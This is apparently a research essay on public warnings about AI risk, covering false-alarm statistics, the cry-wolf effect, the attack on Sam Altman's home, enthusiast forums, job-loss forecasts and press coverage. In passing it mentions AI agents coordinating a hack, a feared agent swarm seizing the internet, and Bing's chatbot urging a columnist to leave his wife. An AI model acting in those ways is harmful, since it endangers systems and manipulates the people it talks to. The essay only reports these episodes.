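The same sum gives a 35% chance that all ten warnings fail. A crank whose warnings come true only 1% of the time would have a 90% chance of failing all ten times. Someone who at first thought the warner equally likely to be either should, after ten failures, put the chance of a crank at about 72%. The failures count against the warner, but less than most people feel they do, and a single success would more than cancel them out.

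James Lewis's list of failed prophecies at CSIS includes peak oil and the 1970s claim that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but he does not judge every warning by past failures. He calls nuclear weapons the only technology to have posed a real existential threat, even though great powers have never fought a nuclear war. He judges that danger by the missiles and their flight times, and he should judge AI the same way. Past failures are especially weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true.

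Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had cited as regulation of dangers that didn't exist. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least 67% confidence that the danger was absent. Four cases met this standard: a swine flu vaccination programme in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting in response to a corn disease. In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. One was acid rain, which American government research found had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests.

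Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their count does not support so strong a conclusion. In another third of the cases the science was still unsettled, and if all of these proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to nearly 40%. Some may prove harmless. They classed mobile phones as unsettled, for example, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between phones and brain cancer. They also counted only false alarms that led to needless regulation. This excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children, because no government restricted the vaccine. It was still a false alarm, and it did harm by making British parents less willing to vaccinate their children.

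Swine flu is the most instructive of the four cases. In January 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine to immunise the whole country. Earlier pandemics had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. On money alone, Ford's alarm was proportionate, because the vaccine was worth buying if it would prevent most of the harm and the chance of an epidemic was above roughly 2–3.5%.

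The epidemic never came, and some of the 40 million people who got the vaccine died as a result. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, though the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others reportedly considered it during a break and thought distribution would take too long. Moving straight from the alarm to injections was a bigger mistake than raising the alarm.

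### Does crying wolf wear people out?

The usual argument for holding back is that people stop listening after too many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for it, because about 75% of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 south-eastern states and matched their answers with the record of warnings in their counties. Respondents thought that about 39% of local warnings were false. The actual average was nearly 90%, and people in counties with higher false-alarm rates did not guess any higher. A county's false-alarm rate also did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies after a warning.

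People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing follows. But Lim and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Simmons and Sutter, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after accounting for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. Deaths are harder evidence than people's own accounts of what they did, so it would be rash to call the harm from false alarms a myth.

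The harm from false alarms is easiest to see where the same alarm keeps failing. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, evacuation sirens repeatedly went off when nothing was wrong. The mayor, who drove up to the evacuation site each time, told Nautilus that "nobody's coming up". A resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

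The formula should also include the harm from lost trust when a forecaster is wrong. In the imaginary dam example, suppose a needless evacuation makes people so much slower to leave next time that it does another $20 million of harm. The threshold for evacuating at once then rises from 1% to about 4.8%. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, a computer model of flood warnings, similarly treats trust as rising and falling with the forecaster's recent record. In that model too, extra false alarms lead to less preparation and more damage, and the best threshold balances them against missed floods. Missed floods also reduce trust, so a forecaster can't protect a reputation simply by keeping quiet.

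Trust in a warning depends partly on how open the warner is about errors and uncertainty. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about errors, because openness can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source. LeClerc and Joslyn, at the University of Washington, found in an experiment that people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). People seem to understand that a warning of a 30% chance of ice is not a false alarm if the road stays dry.

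People who warn about AI could copy the practice, but the tornado research only partly applies to them. A forecaster gives the same kind of warning every spring, and by evening everyone knows whether the storm came. Many different people warn about AI, and they disagree with one another, yet listeners often blame all of them for one speaker's mistake. Critics bring up OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, for example, to answer people who never worked there. A forecaster's 30% can also be judged by the record of past forecasts, but Hubinger has no such record for his 10%, so giving a number may make him clearer without making him more trustworthy.

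### Dangers that vanish because people prepared

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm, because the disaster never happens. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the Year 2000 bug is the standard example. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and rewriting the faulty code. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had invented the danger.

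The quiet on that day was weak evidence of who was right. Suppose an observer thought the bug was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that the repairs, if needed, had a 95% chance of working. Quiet was almost as likely if the bug was dangerous (95%) as if it was harmless (100%), so the observer's estimate that it was dangerous should have fallen only from 50% to 49%. Places that made no repairs, or botched them, give better evidence. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer with the fault got pregnant women's ages wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome. However, Italy and other countries that prepared much less also had few failures. They may have depended less on old software, or used programs that foreign suppliers had already repaired, but some of the money spent elsewhere probably went on unnecessary checks.

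Hansen and Tickner tell a similar story about bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban would also have carried a serious risk, because nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. So in 1978 American regulators lowered the permitted level and required an added ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about 20 years the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths. In 1998 Lieberman and Kwon called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

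If September 2027 passes without the swarm of AI agents that Amodei warned could seize the internet, he may have been wrong, or companies may have strengthened their defences in time. Anyone whose prediction fails can exploit this ambiguity by claiming to have prevented the disaster. Warners can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what evidence a prevented disaster would leave. Logs should show attempted break-ins by the swarm if defences stopped it, but not if it never existed.

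### Distress and violence

Fear harms people whether or not the danger is real. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, respondents reported much less fear and anxiety once a tornado warning had turned out to be false, and felt relief and gratitude instead. A warning that everyone could die by about 2030 can't be shown to be false for years, so it brings no such relief in the meantime. It is unknown how many people AI warnings have seriously distressed. Polls that record "concern" don't measure this, because people can be concerned about something without being seriously distressed by it.

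On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire but hurting no one. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to federal investigators, he wrote of "our impending extinction". He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told a court in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis,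 according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Some commentators blamed the people who warn about AI. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) wrote that "the AI doomers" had begun "visiting violence" on technology companies, blaming a whole movement for what one defendant was accused of. The defendant, Moreno-Gama, had posted two years earlier on a Discord forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was a peripheral member with no role in the organisation. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted that nobody knew why he had moved from online talk to violence.

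In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues more carefully that people who believe the end is near may accept extreme acts to prevent it. Abrams finds such beliefs in the Islamic State and in the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. These parallels make an influence plausible but don't prove it. Violent groups have drawn apocalyptic ideas from many sources, and most people who hold such ideas never hurt anyone. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times.

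If the psychosis account is right, the causal question is even harder to answer. People in a psychotic state often build their delusions from whatever is in the news, so a man who wrote about AI extinction in 2026 might have written about something else in another year. He might also have stayed at home, and one case can't show which would have happened.

The rarity of such attacks also doesn't show that the rhetoric played no part in them. If one listener in 50 million turned violent because of a warning, a warning that reached 100 million people would lead to two attacks on average, even though almost everyone who heard it stayed peaceful. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing threats and attacks before and after a sudden surge of warnings, like the one in September 2026, but they would have to allow for other causes, since hostility to data centres was rising over the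 same months. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, traces anti-technology violence back at least to the Unabomber, who began sending bombs in 1978, and is more worried about copycats.

"Stochastic terrorism" means rhetoric that demonises people and so inspires unknown followers to attack them. Angove (2024) argues in *Stochastic terrorism* that writers on the idea pay too little attention to the role of lies and deceit. An honest estimate that superintelligence might escape control doesn't fit the term well, because it demonises nobody. A claim that named executives are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives comes closer, even if the speaker believes it. People who warn about AI can therefore lower the risk of inspiring attacks without softening their estimate of the danger, by describing what might happen rather than casting anyone as a villain.

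Murder is wrong whatever the threshold formula recommends, and the formula gives little support to attacks on executives anyway. Although any crime looks small beside extinction, the formula recommends an act only if it would reduce the danger, and there is little reason to think that such attacks do. The AI Daily Brief quotes several people who fear AI and made this point after the firebombing. The researcher David Krueger argued that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify a crackdown on dissent. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, pointed out that leaders who support a cause feel like cowards if they seem to be giving in to killers.

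Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already talking about the danger, and that it now leads to violence. He may be right that it adds little, though Coxon, who was little known, spread an old warning further than famous people had. Nobody has shown that activism caused the violence. Altman, who had the most reason to be angry, wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

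## Do enthusiast forums set realistic expectations?

Online enthusiasts were arguing about superintelligence years before Coxon's post brought the subject to the evening news. They gather on Reddit, on the forum LessWrong and in informal groups on X, where words such as "p(doom)" and "doomer" were slang before newspapers explained them. It matters whether their expectations are realistic, because many people take advice from these forums and because an expectation that enough people share can change what happens.

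### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The forecast held for decades partly because chipmakers believed it and planned their factories and research to keep up, each expecting its rivals to do the same.

Sociologists of expectations study how a promise about a technology attracts money, staff and reporters, which make the technology more likely to arrive. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how promises become requirements. Engineers say that something might be possible, and a few years later their funders demand it. Fears can also make a technology more likely to arrive. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky's warnings helped lead to the founding of OpenAI.

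Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies these ideas to AGI. Ordinary hype makes investors hurry in because the opportunity seems about to pass, and it usually fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Nobody can show today that the promise is false, so money and attention can outlast any single disappointment.

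AGI therefore seems both imminent and uncertain. Investors hear that they must act now, though it is unclear what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it would be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this vagueness helps companies. A company that promises a better insulin and fails has little left to sell, but one that promises general intelligence can go on to promise a different use. Belsunces Gonçalves also lists the danger of extinction among the uncertainties, so on this account a frightening forecast holds people's attention much as a hopeful one does.

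This explains how belief in AGI could survive without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is bad, since some true forecasts are also hard to check in advance. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI lacked "clear definition or technical feasibility". The claim about feasibility has become harder to defend since 1,200 agents planned a hack together. AGI still lacks a clear definition, but that is equally a problem for people who are sure it will never come.

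### Who gathers, and what they reward

The biggest of these forums is probably r/singularity, which had more than 955,000 members by mid-2023. Its name refers to a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Members vote on posts and comments, and Reddit shows the popular ones to more people. r/accelerate is for people who want AI sooner, and its moderators ban members who argue for slowing it down. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, attracts many AI safety researchers. Its members favour long arguments with explicit probabilities, and they vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so an unpopular view can still be rated highly.

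Votes can mislead visitors to a forum even if every member is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 members expect AGI within two years and 80 expect it later. If each member posts one forecast, and forecasts of imminent AGI attract four times as many votes as the others, the two groups receive equal shares of the votes. A visitor who judged the forum by its popular posts would think it evenly divided. If members enjoyed gloomy posts, votes would mislead visitors about the chance of disaster in the same way.

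Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe a loose network of overlapping groups on X that includes accelerationists, LessWrong users and people who coax chatbots into strange conversations. Some of them talk about "hyperstition", a blend of "hype" and "superstition" that refers to the idea that a story can make itself come true if enough people act on it. The philosopher Nick Land has described it as a science of self-fulfilling prophecies. When someone spreads a prediction to help make it come true, readers who take it as a forecast will be misled about what that person believes.

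Shanahan and Singler reproduce an exchange from April 2024 in which Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, asked what a pseudonymous user called Janus was doing with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. One user compared it to welcoming an alien creature, another thought it was basically entertainment, and a third, Roko Mijic, called it "engagement farming", meaning a bid for attention. Elmore complained of obfuscation, but after a long argument she wrote that she had come to like Janus a lot. A few threads can't show how typical this is, but they show that people who want to halt AI and people who delight in it reply to each other.

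When forum members call something "hype", they are making a claim about evidence, which others can answer with evidence. "Doomer" describes a person, so it lets readers skip the argument. "Wake-up call", like "sounding the alarm", assumes that the danger is real and implies that anyone who disagrees has failed to notice it.

### What researchers have measured

Studies of these forums have mostly measured mood and topic. For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), Qi, Pan and colleagues at the University of Rochester collected 33,912 comments about AI, posted in 388 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. The most common topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Users of technology forums talked mainly about the technology, while users of other forums talked more about its effects on society, including jobs.

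Their best-known conclusion is that technology forums are more polarised about AI than other forums. The team took the ten subreddits with the most comments, 18,764 in all, and divided them into seven technology forums and three others. Software counted the emotional words, and the technology forums used more positive and more negative ones. The differences were small, at roughly one extra positive word in every 1,800 and one extra negative word in every 1,000, and the result for positive words was only weakly significant.

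Using more positive and negative emotional words also doesn't mean that a group has split into hostile camps. In the technology group, r/singularity supplied 44% of the comments and leaned positive, while r/technology and r/aiwars leaned negative. Pooling these forums could produce the result even if members of each forum broadly agreed among themselves. The grouping is also debatable, because the team counted r/Futurology as a non-technology forum, along with r/slatestarcodex, where readers of Scott Alexander's blog gather.

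*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracks how discussion changed across 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to find recurring topics and a language model to label which posts belonged to each. Predictions about what AI would be able to do fell from 5.6% of posts in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025. Discussion of how language models represent knowledge also fell, from 3.3% to 1.3%, while frustration with product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8%. Dai and colleagues use the term "domestication" for this shift from marvelling at ChatGPT to complaining about it.

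The fall in predictions doesn't mean that expectations became more realistic. People post about what seems new, so someone may still expect AGI by 2030 but no longer think it worth posting. Members who enjoy speculating may also have moved to forums such as r/singularity. Posts about societal collapse and threats to human existence did not fall in the same way. They made up 1.9% of posts in January 2023 and 1.3% at a later peak in April 2025, and the researchers found no reliable trend after correcting for the number of topics tested.

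Forum posts may be a better guide to the present than to the future. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and the increase began when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that would have detected the growth in emotional attachment by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

Neither team checked whether the forums' predictions came true. That would require collecting dated predictions from each forum, scoring them against events, and comparing the results with the record of another group, such as economists. The Rochester team's ten forums do not include r/accelerate, and LessWrong is not on Reddit. Both datasets end before the big warnings of 2026. The samples are also unrepresentative, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people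 who read without posting do not appear in the data. The same caution applies to X, where *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), by Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, found that sentiment was mostly positive, and more positive among people whose occupations were more exposed to AI.

### A warning from February 2026

Without scored forecasts, we can at least follow one famous prediction from the enthusiast world. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, whose company OthersideAI sells an AI writing assistant, posted an essay of about 5,000 words on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Fortune published a shorter version, Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided*. The newsletter AI with Alec, in *AIWA "The One Thing" #06*, put its views at 73 million within 48 hours and 82 million later, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives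 a reported figure of more than 80 million. As with Coxon's post, these figures count views, not readers. Shumer's essay still drew about 80 times as many views as Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic did the same month. Unlike Sharma, Shumer told readers what would happen to their own jobs and what to do about it.

He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when people who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd, and wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. His main evidence was his own work, where he said he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find it built and tested. He wrote that law, finance, medicine and other office work would follow, and cited Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs.

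The Covid comparison is useful only as a reminder that a warning can sound absurd three weeks before it comes true. The swine flu alarm of 1976 had an early phase too, but no epidemic followed, so the fact that the AI warning sounds overblown tells us little about whether it will come true. Pavón makes a stronger objection in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. A virus is "indifferent to human institutions", but AI has to pass through markets, regulation, liability rules and companies' purchasing departments. It replaces a worker only after an employer has bought it, made it work and accepted the blame for its mistakes.

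Adoption of AI has lagged behind its capabilities. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) reports that Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with Accenture, found that AI can now automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks. He also said that only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed. Shumer allowed for some of this, writing that the disruption would "take some time to ripple through the economy", but his comparison to Covid, in which everything changed in about three weeks, suggested something much faster.

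Part of his evidence was circular. He noted that investors had wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in one week that month. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, and some of those investors may have been reading the same forecasts on X as he was.

Shumer's critics made several of the charges that people make against warnings about extinction. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, mostly accused him of doing harm. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. They agreed that AI was powerful, but objected to his "doomsday-packaging" and said that such fear pushes legislators to impose restrictions. They noted that Shumer had since said he did not mean to scare anyone, but argued that an essay that opens with a deadly pandemic will inevitably scare people. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the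 essay claim by claim and found almost no lies, but thought it read like a pitch because Shumer had left out the context.

Others found Shumer's essay useful. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Something Big Is Happening*, told business leaders that the lesson was better governance, "not panic", so that companies could adopt AI without avoidable legal trouble. The newsletter post *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* recommended the essay but criticized Shumer for drawing questionable conclusions from sound facts.

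Shumer has an obvious interest in the matter, since his company sells AI and he invited readers to follow him on X for advice about models. But he mostly told them to subscribe to other companies' chatbots for $20 a month. He also suggested practising for an hour a day, saving more and being cautious about new debt. Extra savings would help in any recession, so even a small chance of disruption justifies them. The daily practice is a bigger request, at about 180 hours over six months. A parent would need much better evidence than the essay contains to steer a child away from university.

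### The job forecasts and the figures so far

Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted AI "will" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but Amodei had said "could". The economist Luis Garicano writes in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of those jobs and push American unemployment as high as 20% within five years. Amodei repeated the warning on television that November and added that the scale and timing were hard to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

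American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce, as Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reported. The lower rate overstates the improvement, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Still, the total does not resemble a collapse. "The AI Jobspocalypse this is not," the bank economist Bill Adams said in Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026).

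At 4.0% unemployment, about 7 million Americans are out of work. At 20%, the top of Amodei's range, it would be about 35 million. To reach 20% by May 2030, five years after he first gave the forecast, unemployment would have to rise by about 0.4 percentage points every month. In the recession that began in December 2007, it rose by about 0.23 points a month for 22 months. Reaching 20% would therefore take a faster rise than in that recession, sustained for nearly twice as long. That is possible, but the required pace increases with each month that unemployment stays flat.

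#### Counting layoffs

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers across the economy lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people a month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains that the count covers announcements, so some of the cuts may not have happened, and that it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies chose not to refill.

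The figure could therefore be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, which critics call "AI-washing", while a firm that quietly stops recruiting graduates never appears in the count. Goldman's estimates suggest that this matters. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the bank thinks AI reduces job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing human tasks, and adds back about 9,000 by helping other workers. At 25,000 a month, replacement would pass 208,000 in less than nine months.

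Monthly figures are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a separate count, recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A single month's figure is too little evidence that the scare has begun or ended.

Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend since 2022. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because they cover different periods and measure different things. A new job for an electrician also doesn't help a graduate who can't find a first job in marketing.

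#### The entry-level evidence

Amodei's forecast was mainly about junior office workers, and the evidence for it is stronger in that group. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below a comparison level. That gap is substantial, though well short of the half in Amodei's forecast, and it appeared little more than a year into his window of one to five years. Other causes, such as high interest rates, may explain some of it.

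The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries and found a weaker effect. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, as had 12% of firms that don't. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that had made cuts said AI played an important part. But where AI did play a part, 47% of employers said inexperienced workers had suffered most, and 9% said the opposite. Both sources suggest that the young are most affected, but their estimates of how many differ.

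Amodei's own company has published calmer views. In July its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. He was describing the present and Amodei the next few years, so this doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, although Fortune's headline for Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presented it that way. In September the Anthropic Institute published three scenarios for white-collar unemployment in 2030, of 2.9%, 4.5% and 17.9%, according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026). White-collar workers are only part of the workforce, so in the worst scenario overall unemployment would reach 20% only if other workers fared even worse.

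#### Which windows are still open

None of the main forecasts has run out of time, although the earliest date in Amodei's window has passed without the losses he described.

| Forecast | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go, with unemployment as high as 20% | May 2025, repeated in November 2025 | Open until May 2030, or November 2030 for the repeat |
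| Shumer: AI could be capable of "massive disruption" by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | Open until 31 December, with no agreed test |
| Shumer: the next two to five years will be disorienting | February 2026 | Open until at least February 2028, with no agreed measure |
| Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist: net losses below 2–4% of jobs over five years | 2026 | Open until 2031 |
| Goldman Sachs: AI could displace one in 11 workers | October 2026 | Open, with the layoffs likely to wait for a recession |

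The deadlines for older forecasts have passed. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, who do much else besides. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly. Shumer's forecast for the end of 2026 is also about capability, and it could come true without anyone losing a job.

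Job figures that show little effect from AI so far are only weak evidence against forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Harvard Gazette that what AI has done to jobs so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to 15 years. For example, someone might give Amodei's forecast a 20% chance, and think that such figures were 80% likely at this stage if he was right and 95% likely if he was wrong. They should then lower their estimate to about 17%.

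Goldman expects a delay because companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If that happens again, a recession would bring many layoffs at once, and it would be hard to tell which of them AI had caused. Forecasts may also be affecting hiring already. The Straits Times reported that uncertainty, some of it about AI, is one reason companies are not filling vacancies. A manager who leaves a junior post empty because AI may soon do the work makes the forecast slightly more accurate, even if AI never becomes able to do it.

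## How do news outlets and paid creators shape the message?

Most people who know that some AI researchers fear a catastrophe have never read the researchers' own words. They heard the warning through newspapers, television or YouTube channels, which chose the headline, the guests and what to leave out. Critics often blame these outlets and creators for public fear of AI. Several researchers have studied newspaper coverage, but their samples end well before the warnings of 2026.

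### Does the press exaggerate?

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated, whom the reporter quoted, and whether the language was grandiose.

They found little hype. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had disappointed, and the complaints were the more common of the two. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings. Five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The newspapers differed a good deal:

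| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |

Overall, 46% of the articles stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs, but nearly half of all the articles came from the Wall Street Journal. If each newspaper counted equally, the shares would be about 42% and 40%.

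An article's tone also correlated with its choice of sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The quotations may not have caused the difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the maker, and one investigating biased software will call someone else.

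Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that the share of AI news articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, covering the six months before and the six months after the launch. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a crime.

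Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. These percentages cover only sentences that mentioned danger, not all AI coverage. Much of the rise came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled, to just under a third of the danger-related sentences.

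Both results can be true. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, and Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription-only sites, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. The two teams also measured different things, and a cautious article can still contain an alarming sentence. Vicsek and colleagues counted only hopeful exaggeration as hype, so a newspaper full of frightening predictions would have scored low for hype.

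The growth in the number of articles mattered more than the change in tone. The 18 sites published 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 after it. Based on the shares above, the number with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377, or 7.6 times as many. If reporters had become no more alarmist and the share had stayed the same, that number would still have grown 6.4 times, and a regular reader would have seen far more talk of danger.

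Neither team measured exaggeration, the gap between what a newspaper prints and what the evidence supports. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of language about warning tripled, and they suggest that coverage may have become alarmist. But the later six months included the call for a six-month pause, Hinton's departure from Google and, in the last two days, the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A newspaper that accurately reported these additional warnings would show the same increase.

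### Who sets the agenda

News outlets also influence which subjects people think about, regardless of what they say about them, an effect political scientists call agenda-setting. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who sets the agenda on AI in Sweden. They searched newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Three academics divided up the articles and judged whether each one's core argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk.

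Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians wrote 14. Of the 11 articles about long-term risk, academics wrote eight, mixed teams two, and people in industry one. Politicians, campaigning organisations and computer scientists wrote none of these. Computer scientists mostly wrote about near-term risks. The same person wrote all four of the long-term articles by mathematicians.

In Sweden, at least until late 2023, a handful of professors raised the risk of human extinction from AI on the opinion pages, which is some evidence against the idea that technology executives invented the subject to sell products. But the sample is small, and editors decide which submissions to print. Opinion pages also show only who is arguing, so they aren't evidence of whom readers believe.

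### How the ChatGPT story grew

In the United States, reporters and companies gave each other material. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traced this exchange through the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024.

AI companies first presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. An early ChatGPT page invited users to "Ask me anything", although the program generated likely sequences of words and often made up facts. Then users and reporters discovered that chatbots could be unsettling. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. As competitors hurried out their products, the newspaper covered the competition as an arms race. Open letters later that year added warnings about the end of the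 world to the coverage. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a sentence about extinction from one of the letters in a speech to the European Parliament.

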